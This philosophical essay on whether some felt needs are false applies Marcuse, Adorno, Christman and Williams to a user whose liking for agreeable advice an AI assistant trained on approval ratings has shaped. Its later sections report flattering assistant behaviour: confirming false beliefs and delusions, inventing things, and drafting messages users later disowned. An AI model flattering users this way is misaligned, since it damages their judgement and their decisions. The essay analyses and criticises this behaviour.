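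Marcuse doesn't think he has to wait for free people to tell him whether they need food, clothing, lodging and relief from toil. He treats meeting these needs as a universally valid standard. Fitzgerald raises a doubt even about food, quoting the philosopher of education R. F. Dearden. Someone on a religious fast can reject the norm of health behind the statement that he needs to eat. But a person who fasts for a month isn't asking for food to be unavailable. We can be fairly sure that free people would want food to be available, whatever they did with it, so the objection that nobody can know which needs are true is wrong about vital needs.

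The objector has a stronger case with amplifiers and agreeable advice. Still, "cannot be known" might mean only that nobody can be certain. When a patient is unconscious, the surgeon asks the patient's daughter what her mother would have wanted. The daughter may be wrong, but her answer is much better than a guess. Similar evidence exists about needs. If a firm guarantees that nobody will lose a promotion by going home at five, and half the staff stop taking work home, we have learned something about what they wanted before. This doesn't tell us what they would want in a free society, but a critic of one firm may not need to know that.

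Marcuse does need to know it, because his charge is against society as a whole, and no experiment of this size would solve the problem he faces there. The free people to whom he leaves the final judgment would be preconditioned too. Their new conditions would have helped form their approval of those conditions, much as the assistant helped form Ruth's five-star rating. Suppose most of these people still wanted a new amplifier every year. Marcuse could admit that he had been wrong about amplifiers, or he could say that the people weren't free yet. If he can always give the second reply, nothing they say could count against him, and his calling a need false is arbitrary.

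Marcuse could answer the objection by stating beforehand what makes people free enough to judge their needs, without mentioning what they would choose. His chapter suggests some conditions. Economic freedom would mean freedom from the daily struggle to earn a living, and political freedom would mean freedom from politics that people can't effectively control. An investigator could check both without examining what people choose. Marcuse admits, however, that he can describe the new freedoms "only in negative terms", as the absence of present restraints. His account of intellectual freedom also includes abolishing "public opinion" together with its makers, but he doesn't explain who would abolish them, an omission that will concern readers of Isaiah Berlin.

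### Whether a critic needs special authority

A critic who calls a need false can't settle the question the way a judge settles a case, where the parties must comply even if they think the judge is wrong. Marcuse didn't claim that kind of authority. But the critic's opinion can still be worth more than other people's if he has evidence for it. Similarly, a surveyor can't force a family to stop living under an unsafe chimney, but they should probably believe his warning because he can show them the cracks.

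Fitzgerald argues that every statement about what people need relies on some model of a good or healthy human being. If that model is an ambitious person, people need competition, while on another model they need trust and cooperation. He thinks facts can't settle which model is right, and neither can universal agreement, any more than it could make the earth flat.

Fitzgerald is right that judgements about needs contain value judgements, as Marcuse acknowledged. But so do many statements that nobody calls arbitrary. An engineer who says that a bridge is unsafe relies on measurements of the steel and on a view about how many deaths are too many. Fitzgerald's closing warning against theories of need, addressed to those who "value individual freedom", also rests on a value, so it would be arbitrary too if that were enough to make a judgement arbitrary.

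Marcuse's particular values remain open to attack. Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, calls his moral theory "somewhat tentative and inchoate". Parekh shows that Marcuse moves from the worth of human life to a universal right to a full life, then relies largely on Freud's theory of the instincts to say what a full life is. Someone who accepts the starting point but rejects Freud would have little reason to accept Marcuse's account of which pleasures fulfil people and which merely keep them quiet. This criticism is more damaging than the general objection because it identifies where his argument lacks support.

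MacIntyre's question about how Marcuse escaped indoctrination still needs an answer. Marcuse wrote that social controls had affected "even individual protest" at its roots, and if he meant this without exception, he could answer only by weakening the claim. According to *Ideology and Practical Rationality*, a study of the dispute between the two men, MacIntyre agreed that the old Marxist hope of liberation was no longer valid, but he refused to conclude that ideology has inescapably captured people today. If MacIntyre was right, Marcuse exaggerated, and so does anyone who calls people so unfree that nobody can learn what they would want if they were free. People who can still reason can listen to a critic's case and tell him what he has got wrong, and he can learn something about their needs from their replies.

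### A gambler, a flat with damp, and how much the objection would rule out

A gambler at three in the morning says sincerely that he has never been happier and needs one more hour. His sister thinks the need is a bad one. If she appeals to what he would think in a clearer state, an objector can say that she can't know that. If she appeals to her own opinion, the objector can say that it has no special authority. The same reasoning protects a dishonest seller who has painted over the damp in a flat, because the buyer loves the flat and endorses her choice, and anyone who calls the flat defective is using a standard that she doesn't yet share.

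An objector who accepted these results would have given up the ordinary ideas of addiction and fraud. Few would go that far, and Hayek didn't. He recalls Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance, and allows that we may regard this as "a misguided effort". He also grants that others often persuade people to spend unwisely. But he rejects the inference that such people have no important needs left to satisfy.

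The objector can fairly reply that these cases are easy to check. The sister can wait until breakfast. The buyer's friend can show her the damp and see whether she still wants the flat. In both cases the person decides for themselves, and the only change is one they would recognise as an improvement, such as a night's sleep or a true report. Marcuse's test is much harder to carry out because it requires a different society.

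This reply narrows the objection from the claim that calling any felt need false is arbitrary to the claim that doing so is less justified when the test is harder to carry out. Ruth is much closer to the buyer than to Marcuse's consumer, because someone can show her what a neutral adviser makes of her lease. If she reads the adviser's letter and still prefers the assistant's version, the critic's case is weaker but not refuted, since her taste may have changed too much for one letter to affect it. The test is far harder to carry out for the need to love and hate what others love and hate, so the objection keeps most of its force there.

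A list of symptoms can't replace such tests. The political scientist Christian Bay, whose work Fitzgerald discusses alongside Marcuse's, proposed that people need whatever they can't stay healthy without for long. He counted suicide, psychosis, severe neurosis and severe addiction as the clearest signs that a crucial need had gone unmet. Fitzgerald answers that an old person in pain from incurable cancer may rationally decide to die. This shows that the signs can mislead, but not that we can never recognise an addiction, and Fitzgerald offers no similar counterexample for addiction. Bay later dropped the approach, partly because it could reveal a need only after someone had become ill.

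### Judging a need and overriding it

Much of the hostility to Marcuse concerns what people might do after calling a need false. The philosopher Antony Flew, whom Fitzgerald cites with approval, argued that talking about people's supposed needs instead of their expressed wants is often the mark of an authoritarian. Solinas, in *Sui paradossi della critica esterna*, finds a drift towards paternalism in Marcuse and connects it with the great distance between this kind of critic and the society he describes. MacIntyre thought that Marcuse left people a choice between two elites, the repressive one they had and the liberating one he hoped for.

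Fitzgerald goes further and says that Marcuse's utopia must involve an educational dictatorship. The passage he quotes doesn't settle this, because there Marcuse expresses his own doubts about the idea. "Repressive Tolerance" is better evidence for Fitzgerald's claim. In it, Marcuse argued that the tolerance of advanced democracies was a deceit, and he was willing to withdraw tolerance from movements he considered regressive. That would mean silencing other people's opinions as well as judging them, so the charge of paternalism is fair and perhaps too mild.

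Even a well-founded distinction between true and false needs would not by itself justify overriding the needs judged false. Bay, who shared much of Marcuse's outlook, wrote that "To do people good against their own will is to serve people badly". Such a distinction might make paternalism more tempting, since officials who are sure they know what people need have less reason to ask them.

A company that makes an assistant can act on such a judgement more or less forcefully. It might show Ruth a note about the advantages of blunt advice, give her a setting for it, or make it the default and let her change it back. It might also remove the agreeable manner altogether, so that she has to go elsewhere for encouragement. Each step takes more of the decision away from her, and the company needs better evidence for the last than for the first. Berlin's accusation of impersonation would apply if the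 company then told her that this was what she had really wanted.

The company can't stay neutral by leaving the assistant as agreeable as it was. Ruth didn't choose that manner. Before she first opened the program, someone at the company had already decided how much users' approval should count in training. Marcuse had would-be liberators in mind when he rejected the idea of a tribunal that decides people's needs, but a company that trains an assistant to be agreeable also helps decide which needs its users develop.

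## Attempts to ground the distinction without arbitrariness

A company that trains an assistant would benefit from a way to judge users' needs that doesn't come down to somebody's taste. Philosophers have proposed asking what harm people suffer if they go without something, or what they themselves would endorse in better conditions. Adorno thought that nobody could sort needs into true and false in a society like his, and he tried to criticise needs without sorting them this way.

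### What people must have to avoid harm

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that every claim about need leaves out a purpose, and that only the purpose matters. If a man needs a match to set fire to a barn, we have no reason to give him one. David Wiggins, the British philosopher who wrote the essay "Claims of Need" (1985), disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he thought that the word "need" sometimes already contains its purpose, which is to avoid harm. For example, we don't have to ask why a baby needs a clean nappy.

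Wiggins calls a need vital if going without would be bad for the person, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would do instead. By this test, a diabetic has a vital need for insulin but not for a particular brand of tea, however much she likes it.

On Wiggins's account, as Colton (2023) summarises it in *To Have a Need*, a person needs something, roughly, if she has it in every realistic future in which she comes to no harm. Colton objects that this leaves out too many needs. Suppose you wake at sunset in a desert, wearing shorts, and the night will be dangerously cold. You would say you need a campfire, and also warm clothes, and also a dune buggy. But each of these saves you in only some of the futures in which you survive, so by Wiggins's test you need none of them. You need only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". Colton proposes comparing two futures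 instead. A person needs something if her life would be worse without it than with it, in a way that matters for reaching a satisfactory life.

Ruth could avoid a ruinous lease if she listened to her brother-in-law, if she paid a solicitor, or if the bank refused her the loan. Wiggins's test implies that she needs none of these in particular, but Colton's implies that she may well need her brother-in-law if he is the only person likely to warn her in time.

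In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough worked out what people need to avoid serious harm, an argument Gough restates in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (2014). They define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", whatever that vision is, and distinguish it from feeling anxious or unhappy. A nun, a poacher and a town councillor want very different lives, but to pursue any aim, each must be well enough to act, and able to form aims and work out how to achieve them. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone's basic needs are physical health and autonomy.

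They define autonomy as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, her understanding of her own culture, and her opportunities to do things that matter in it. They also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, at which people can compare their culture's rules with those of other cultures, question their own, and work with other people to change them.

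Everyone needs food, but some people meet that need with rice and others with herring. Doyal and Gough therefore distinguish needs from "satisfiers", the particular things that meet them. Between the two they list eleven intermediate needs, such as clean water, protective housing, economic security and close relationships, which they think people have in every culture.

These theories identify needs, but identifying false needs takes a further step. Most wants aren't needs in this sense, and there is nothing wrong with them. But Gough points out that people can desire things that keep them from meeting their needs. A critic could reasonably call a felt need false when satisfying it deprives the person of something she must have to avoid serious harm.

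Going without agreeable advice wouldn't seriously harm Ruth, but her taste for it might if it leads her to sign a lease that takes her savings or keeps her estranged from her family. It could also reduce her critical autonomy, if she loses the ability to consider arguments against her own plans. Marcuse feared that contented people would lose a similar ability, though he was concerned with their ability to criticize their society.

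Judging needs by harm, as Gough argues, has the advantage that the standard doesn't depend on wants shaped by the institutions being judged. Whether a diabetic needs insulin depends on her body, and she may need it without having heard of it. Likewise, whether the rent on Ruth's lease is too high doesn't depend on what the assistant has taught her to enjoy hearing.

### Whether "serious harm" brings the dispute back

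An objector can reply that people disagree about harm as much as they do about needs. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people need whatever they require to flourish, while David Miller says they need what they require for a minimally decent life in their own society. Suppose the garden centre fails and Ruth goes back to managing the dental practice, with ten years of debt and no holidays. She may still have a decent life by local standards, so by Miller's measure she perhaps didn't need the warning she never got, though by Anscombe's she certainly did.

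The British philosopher Kate Soper makes a related argument against Doyal and Gough in a review also called *A Theory of Human Need*. She argues that an abstract list of needs is hard to dispute but gives little practical guidance, while a specific list risks presenting one culture's idea of a good life as everybody's need. If Aristotle had tried to be specific, she suggests, he might have felt obliged to say that male citizens needed good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions, and that women and slaves needed something else. Doyal and Gough take this risk by using Sweden's level of provision as their long-term standard, because Sweden does best on average when they compare countries' welfare statistics.

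Gough replies with examples in which cultures differ less than one might expect. People explain tuberculosis in many ways, but it disables them regardless. They also regard their condition as abnormal and try to overcome it, unless famine or plague has made most people around them ill too. The symptoms of severe depression, such as hopelessness and lack of energy, disable people in similar ways across cultures.

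Doyal replies in *Thinking about Human Need* that even those who reject universal needs prefer a society with many ways of life to a dictatorship. They presumably prefer it because people flourish in it, but they can't say what flourishing is without some account of what people need. This is a fair reply to someone who denies all universal standards, but it doesn't establish that health and autonomy are the right ones. A woman who has joined a strict religious order may agree that everyone needs health and the basic ability to choose, and still deny that she needs to question the order's rules. Soper herself prefers Doyal and Gough's project to relativism, because people who don't care about others' deprivation can use respect for cultural difference as an excuse to ignore it.

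Theorists of harm also disagree about how to treat a desire that someone can't get rid of. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that some such desires, including addictions, can create morally important needs, because denying the person what he craves will harm him. If Ruth became so attached to her assistant that she couldn't stop wanting its approval, Frankfurt's account might make that approval a need with a serious claim on others. Doyal and Gough would count it as a need only if losing it left her unable to function, since they don't consider unhappiness alone a serious harm.

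So the dispute returns, but it is narrower. Ruth and almost everyone else would agree that bankruptcy harms her. People will disagree more about whether losing her appetite for criticism harms her if the loss never has visible bad effects.

### What a fully informed Ruth would want

A critic can base the standard on the person herself by asking what that person would want if she knew more. In "Facts and Values" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton held that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full information and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls this kind of theory an "Ideal Advisor" account and finds versions of it in the work of several other philosophers, including John Rawls.

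The phrase "want herself to want" matters because a fully informed Ruth already knows how the lease will turn out and has no use for advice, so the question is what she would want for the Ruth who doesn't know. She might well want that Ruth to hear the objections first when she is about to sign something, and to get some encouragement on the evening after the bank has turned her down. If so, she would want Ruth to have less of the taste on some occasions than on others, but she wouldn't condemn the taste itself.

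Loeb (1995) explains that such theories are attractive because they combine the idea that something can't be good for a person if it is unconnected to anything that could motivate her with the idea that her motives improve when she understands the facts. They also avoid part of Marcuse's difficulty with free people, because we can define "informed" without mentioning what an informed person would choose.

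But nobody has full information about all the lives they could lead, and David Sobel doubts that the idea makes sense. His *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because the limits these theories remove play a fundamental role in "shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, a man who has lived all his life on one small island might love it as people love the only place they have known. An adviser who knew from the inside what ten thousand other lives were like couldn't love the island in that way. She might recommend that he leave, but her capacity to care about places would be very different from his, so it is hard to see why her recommendation should settle what is good for him.

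We also could not decide whether to follow Ruth's January outlook or her April one just by gathering more information, since both could be free of factual mistakes.

The best reply drops the requirement of full information. Ruth doesn't have to know ten thousand lives to choose between two kinds of advice about a lease. A friend could show her the clause on leaving early, a solicitor's opinion, and what happened to a dozen similar businesses, and then see which adviser she turns to. This keeps Loeb's point about facts, since correcting a particular mistake is an improvement even if complete knowledge is impossible. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and the test can't detect a change in Ruth's taste if she understands every fact and still dislikes hearing objections.

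### Learning where a taste came from

The American philosopher John Christman offers a test that does apply to a changed taste. He built on theories by Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, in which a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Ruth would easily pass their test, because she approves of her taste for agreeable advice. Christman also considers how the person came to have the desire, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards as a crucial advance.

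In a 1991 article, Christman set out conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. The first, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that her lack of resistance not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

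To apply this to Ruth, someone would have to explain to her how months of praise from an assistant trained partly on users' approval had changed her taste, then ask whether she would have tried to stop it if she had noticed. The cookery student, told how her course taught her to like bitter leaves, probably won't mind and will keep eating them. Ruth might be appalled, or she might say she was glad to be rid of her brother-in-law's tone.

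Christman's test concerns the origin of a desire, as Marcuse's first condition does, but it doesn't require proof that a group with an interest in repression imposed the desire. The test therefore needn't treat Martin differently from his neighbour, who runs the same companion model at home for free. If both men would have resisted becoming so attached, neither is autonomous in this respect, whoever made money from it. The test doesn't measure harm, though, since a man may approve of every step by which he came to love cigarettes and still die from smoking them.

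The difficulty is that when Ruth reflects on the process in April, she judges it with the taste it gave her. If she came to enjoy agreement and resent objections through it, she will probably think well of it for giving her so much agreement. Christman's further conditions would exclude her approval if months of praise had inhibited her reflection. But to show this, a critic must say how well she would have reflected without the praise, and Ruth may dispute his answer.

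The critic can't solve this by imagining a Ruth whom nothing has shaped. *The Neo-Hegelian Theory of Freedom and the Limits of Emancipation* (2015) draws on Hegel's argument that a person's history and commitments frame her choices. Without them, we can't explain how she decides anything. The Ruth of January had been shaped too, partly by her brother-in-law over the years.

A defender of Christman can require only that this assistant hasn't influenced Ruth's judgement. Before she starts using it, while it can't yet affect her memory of what she used to like, she could write down which changes in her taste she would want to resist. She could also reconsider in April, after a few weeks without the assistant and some evenings with people who disagree with her. If she gives the same answer both times, that is good evidence. If her answers differ, we have no neutral way to choose between them,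 because the January answer may only show that she was used to harsh treatment.

A strict version of the test would also disqualify many ordinary wants. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses a similar problem in politics, where a government's legitimacy may seem to depend on citizens having more self-knowledge than most of them do. His 1991 test is easier to pass, since Ruth need not have traced her taste to its source, as long as she wouldn't have resisted it if she had. But it is harder to find out what someone would have done than what they did.

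### Why Adorno refused to sort needs

On 30 June 1942, a group of German exiles including Marcuse, Horkheimer and the playwright Bertolt Brecht met at the Adornos' home in Los Angeles to prepare seminars on needs. According to the *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’*, Friedrich Pollock, an economist at the Institute, asked whether a planned form of capitalism could end economic crises and satisfy the needs of the masses. Marcuse worried that capitalism might achieve socialism's aims before socialism could, and asked how to prevent that. Pollock recorded the answer as "Don't know". Adorno wanted the group to study mass culture to understand historically how genuine needs differ from false ones, but within about two months he had apparently changed his mind.

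In *Theses on Need*, Adorno (1942) argues that a theory can't decide in advance which needs are right or wrong. It can't use nature as the standard, because even hunger is partly social. A hungry man needs food that doesn't disgust him, and what disgusts him depends on the history of the people he grew up among. A theory also can't rank needs by depth, for example by placing a taste for Beethoven above a taste for Bette Davis, because large companies had taken over both, and Adorno thought a symphony conducted by Toscanini was no better than the next entertainment film.

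He connects the difficulty with class society, in which the things that keep people alive also keep them subordinate. A worker may really need the cinema to face the factory on Monday, but only because his life has to be organised around being fit for work there. Nobody can therefore divide his need neatly into a human part and a part that comes from repression.

Marcuse later wrote that people must undo their repressive needs. Adorno proposed almost the opposite. He wanted production to aim directly at satisfying people's needs, "including the ones produced by capitalism, and especially these", and he expected the needs to change as a result. He thought a classless society would probably close most of its cinemas and radio stations, since they already served hardly anybody. He wrote that it was absurd to think a revolutionary society would call for Hedy Lamarr's bad acting or Campbell's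 bad soups.

An obvious objection is that Adorno is again separating true needs from false ones. If nobody can tell them apart, as he claims, he can't know that people will stop wanting Hedy Lamarr. Nevasto (2019), in *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, calls this claim the "indistinguishability thesis" and asks how Adorno can then criticise capitalism for giving people false needs. Nevasto also asks what it would mean to satisfy every existing need unconditionally. Some people have political resentments that cause them real anguish, and Adorno can't have wanted society to satisfy those.

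Adorno's remark about Lamarr does less damage to his argument if we read it as a forecast. If a free society kept its film stars, the forecast would be wrong, but he could still have been right that nobody in 1942 could sort true needs from false ones. Resentment is a harder problem, because a man who longs to see his neighbours driven out has a felt need that it would be monstrous to satisfy. Adorno says that questions about satisfying needs must go together with the suffering of most of humanity. That gives a reason to refuse the man, but Adorno doesn't defend giving suffering this authority.

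### What criticism is possible without sorting

Adorno says criticism should start with needs whose available satisfaction denies people the fulfilment they seek, as with films that promise an escape from drudgery. The critic can notice this by comparing what people seek with what they get, without a list of true needs. Nevasto relates this to Marx's criticism of religion, in which people long for a substitute because they can't get the real thing in the world.

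This kind of criticism fits Ruth well. She enjoys the assistant's praise for her garden centre plan because she takes it as a sign that the plan is good. But if the assistant would have praised a bad plan just as warmly, its praise can't give her the assurance she wants. A friend could test this by giving the assistant an obviously bad plan, such as selling ice cream from an unheated shed in January, and reading her the reply. If the assistant objects to that plan, this criticism fails, and Ruth has better reason to trust its praise than her family thinks.

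The criticism doesn't apply if Ruth knows the praise is worthless as evidence and only wants a pleasant half-hour before bed. In that case she is getting what she wants, as she would from a warm bath.

Adorno also wanted critics to ask how individual needs relate to the survival of monopoly, meaning the concentrated economic power of his time. In Ruth's case, this means asking how far the company depends on users' liking for agreement, and why software is the easiest place for her to find encouragement at the end of a working day. The answers may be damning even if nobody can say whether her need is true or false. They would also be criticisms of the company, or of the way people live, rather than of Ruth.

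Even this approach assumes a standard. Nevasto finds one in Adorno's complaint that capitalism treats people as means of production when they are capable of setting conscious ends for themselves. Valuing that capacity assumes less than a list of needs does, and Doyal and Gough rely on something similar when they make autonomy a basic need, but a critic still has to defend why it matters so much.

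### Where the standards disagree about Ruth

Suppose the garden centre goes bankrupt in its third year, largely because of the lease. Suppose also that when Ruth learns how the assistant changed her taste, she says sincerely that she wouldn't have resisted, because those were her happiest evenings in years. Her need for agreeable advice was then false if we judge it by harm, even though the taste was her own if we judge it by its history.

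Colton argues that people can need protection from dangers that never materialise, just as a driver who arrives safely still needed a seat belt. Suppose Ruth's business thrives, but she signed a lease that would have ruined most people in her position. She still needed a warning and was lucky to do without it. A critic who counts only the harm that happened would miss this. And if Ruth is furious to learn how her taste changed, she fails Christman's test even if her business succeeds.

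| Standard | When it counts against Ruth's taste for agreeable advice | Evidence required | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | If the taste costs her something she must have, or puts it in serious danger | What happens to the savings, relationships and decisions of similar people, with and without agreeable advice | How large a loss or risk has to be, and whether losing the appetite for criticism is itself a harm |
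| Informed endorsement | If, knowing more, she would want herself to want different advice | Which adviser she chooses after seeing the lease terms, a neutral opinion and the record of similar businesses | Which facts are relevant, and whether to follow her January outlook or her April one |
| Endorsement of the history | If she would have resisted the way the taste developed | A record of her views in January, an honest account of the training, and her reaction after some time away | What counts as inhibiting her reflection, and what to do if her two answers differ |
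| Criticism without sorting | Gives no verdict of true or false, but objects if she seeks something from praise that it can't provide | What she takes the praise to show, whether the assistant praises bad plans too, and who depends on her liking it | What she is really after, and why people's own ends should have such importance |

The experiments on agreeable advice provide only a little of this evidence. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to repair a quarrel, which bears on harm, but they didn't tell participants how agreeable advice might change their tastes and ask whether they would have resisted that change. A fairly inexpensive study could fill that gap.

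Each standard still requires judgement, but a critic who uses one no longer bases his case on his own preference. He has to say what would change his mind, such as healthy savings or a calm answer from Ruth after three weeks away, and she can hold him to it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness in cases like hers, where the evidence can be obtained, but it doesn't justify Marcuse's verdict that most of a whole society's prevailing needs are false.

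### Why a false need gives nobody the right to override it

A diabetic's need for insulin gives a chemist a reason to supply it, but does not give anyone the right to inject her against her will. Similarly, a critic with good grounds for calling someone's need false has a reason to tell them, but needs further reasons to justify deciding for them.

The philosopher James Griffin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which even a correct theory of needs would be a poor guide. A group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment and a library extension. Exercise serves their health, which is a need, while the library serves an aim that only scholars have, but they want the library more. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to provide the equipment instead, because the scholars themselves should weigh their health against the rest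 of their lives.

Doyal admits that "need" is one of the first words self-proclaimed authorities use to justify their power. Gough tries to guard against this by requiring experts to combine what they know with the experience of the people whose needs are in question. Those people can help decide how to meet a need but can't redefine the basic needs. That restriction is reasonable in a theory, because a vote can't change whether people need clean water, but it would be dangerous in an institution, where the officials who define the need may also control the supply. Adorno imagined commissions of such officials that would classify needs, decide that man does not live by bread alone, and replace part of an already inadequate bread ration with Gershwin records.

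Even if Ruth's taste isn't autonomous by Christman's test, overriding it still overrides Ruth. Someone who used the test to deny this would repeat the impersonation Berlin described. If she failed the test, she objected to a change in her taste that she hadn't noticed or agreed to. A company that quietly trained her back to liking criticism would be doing the same thing to her again. It could instead tell her what had happened, offer her a blunter adviser and let her choose.

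To justify overriding her, someone would have to show that the harm was grave, that she couldn't make the decision even with help, and that milder steps had failed or would fail. They would also have to explain why they should be the one to step in, and who could stop them if they were wrong. A nurse can often show all this when a delirious patient pulls out his drip, and the justification hardly depends on whether the patient's need is true or false.

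People may even be entitled to override a true need. A man with infectious tuberculosis needs company, but a health officer may still be right to keep visitors away for a few weeks. Ruth's brother-in-law could be right about every evening she spends with the assistant and still not be entitled to hide her phone.

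## What users' approval shows when the assistant has shaped their tastes

Ruth's brother-in-law has no right to hide her phone, but he can dispute what her five out of five proves without a list of true needs. He only has to ask whether she would have given the same score to an assistant that was bad for her. If a restaurant hands out comment cards after the third free brandy, diners will sincerely praise the food whether or not it was good, so the owner learns very little about his cook from the cards.

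Users' approval is weak evidence for a product to the extent that the product would have caused that approval even if it were bad. Critics don't need their own definition of "bad" because they can use whatever claim the approval is cited to support. If a company cites approval to show that its assistant helps people make better decisions, then "bad" means that the assistant doesn't help them do so.

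A company could try to avoid the argument by defining a good assistant as one that users approve of, so that ratings measure quality directly. But Ruth would judge the assistant differently by her January taste than by her April taste, so the company would have to say which taste counts. It would also be giving up the claim that the assistant does her any good beyond pleasing her.

Horkheimer and Adorno similarly called the public's approval part of the system, but they didn't ask how much that approval might still be worth.

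### Williams's critical theory principle

In his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams considered what makes a state's power legitimate. He thought a state must first provide order, safety and trust, and that it fails if it becomes another thing for people to fear. It therefore owes everyone it claims authority over an explanation of how its rule differs from one group terrorising another, and "we won" is not an explanation. Williams called this the Basic Legitimation Demand. The Spartans didn't try to meet it with the Helots, whom they subjugated and openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war against the Helots on taking office.

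Williams argues that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the acceptance is itself "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". He calls this the critical theory principle. A ruler therefore can't justify his power just by saying that his subjects accept his explanation, because that power may have drilled them into accepting it. Williams thinks the principle plainly applies when people at the bottom of a racial hierarchy accept the reasons that those at the top give for it.

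Williams thought the principle was sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced by". Any government that runs schools has some influence on what its citizens think of it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as the question of whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they hadn't been subject to force. For Ruth, the corresponding question is whether she would still approve of the assistant if it hadn't praised her for months.

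Other philosophers have doubted that Williams was entitled to the principle. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, discusses an objection by Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, whom they read as holding that a government can be legitimate because its subjects believe in it, even if it helped produce that belief. Williams wanted to derive legitimacy from the nature of politics, without prior moral rules, and they argue that he can't derive the critical theory principle that way. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also finds the principle in tension with Williams's approach.

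Rossi defends the principle by treating it as a point about evidence. A scholar may be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on her own review of it. Similarly, "father knows best" is an unreliable belief if people acquired it from fathers who had power over them. Rossi adds that exposing how people acquired such a belief removes a reason to support an institution but doesn't prove that the institution is bad.

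This version is the most useful for judging a product. Whether Williams could derive his principle from politics is a serious problem for political philosophers, but a company's critics don't need to solve it to see why users' approval isn't an independent check on an assistant that shaped their tastes.

### Whether the principle covers a product that people may leave

Williams was writing about power that can imprison people, whereas Ruth can switch to another assistant without being punished. He says a justification is certainly needed when someone coerces a person and also claims that she would be wrong to fight back. The company does neither. It would be a stretch to say that it owes her the kind of justification a state owes its subjects, and critics who describe chatbots as regimes are claiming more than Williams's argument supports.

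However, the argument about evidence doesn't depend on force. Nobody coerces the diners in the brandy example. Rossi thinks the principle should extend to political power that isn't coercive, and the referee example doesn't involve political power at all. We can therefore use the principle to ask how strong Ruth's approval is as evidence, without deciding whether anyone rules her.

If she could easily go elsewhere, her staying adds some evidence. But she would leave if she became dissatisfied, and the assistant may have influenced what satisfies her. She also has fewer alternatives since she stopped ringing her brother-in-law.

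People's freedom to leave can make the ratings misleading. Users who can't bear flattery stop using a flattering assistant, and so stop rating it, which raises its average score without making anyone happier. Kirk and colleagues' paper on personalised assistants mentions "missing ratings" in recommender systems, a problem that raises the same worry about whose opinions a company never hears.

### How much a rating is worth

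Suppose that 100 of 200 users have an assistant that is good for them and the other 100 have one that is bad for them, and that users approve of a good assistant 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Then 90 users approve of a good assistant and 30 approve of a bad one. If all we know about a user is that she approves, the chance that her assistant is good is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

Now suppose that bad assistants shape their users' tastes, which lifts approval of them to 80%. Then 90 users approve of a good assistant and 80 approve of a bad one, so the chance falls to 90 out of 170, or 53%. The general formula, if good and bad assistants are equally common, is

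P(good | approval) = g / (g + b)

where g is the rate at which people approve of good assistants and b is the rate at which they approve of bad ones. Approval is informative when g is much larger than b. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see what happens as b rises while g stays at 90%:

| Approval of bad assistants | Chance the assistant is good if its user approves | Chance it is good if its user disapproves |
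|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 55% | 62% | 18% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 95% | 49% | 67% |

At 80%, approval has lost most of its value as evidence, but it still counts slightly in the assistant's favour. So a critic who treats Ruth's five stars as a sign that something is wrong goes too far. Approval is evidence against an assistant only if people approve of bad assistants more often than good ones, as in the last row.

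The 55% row describes a company that thinks its assistant is as likely as not to shape users' tastes, since 55% is halfway between 30% and 80%. The company could learn a lot by finding out whether it does.

Complaints also become less informative as shaping increases, but in this example they lose less of their value than approval does. At 80%, a user's approval raises the chance from 50% to 53%, while her disapproval lowers it to 33%. A company in this position should therefore pay more attention to an unhappy user than to a happy one.

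Even with a billion ratings, a company could measure its approval rate precisely and still not know how much of it was due to the assistant's influence on the raters. The argument applies to good products too. If a cookery school teaches its students to like bitter leaves, their praise for the school is weaker evidence than it looks, but the school can also serve its food to people it hasn't taught.

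### Ratings of conversations that may weaken people's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the case in the last row of the table can occur. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's judgement. The assistant might confirm a false belief, the user might let it decide moral questions for her, or she might let it make decisions and write messages that ought to express her own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a single conversation whether any harm followed.

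Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of problem, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief also scored above average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then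 came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Users do rate an assistant down for this sort of harm if they notice it while they can still leave a rating.

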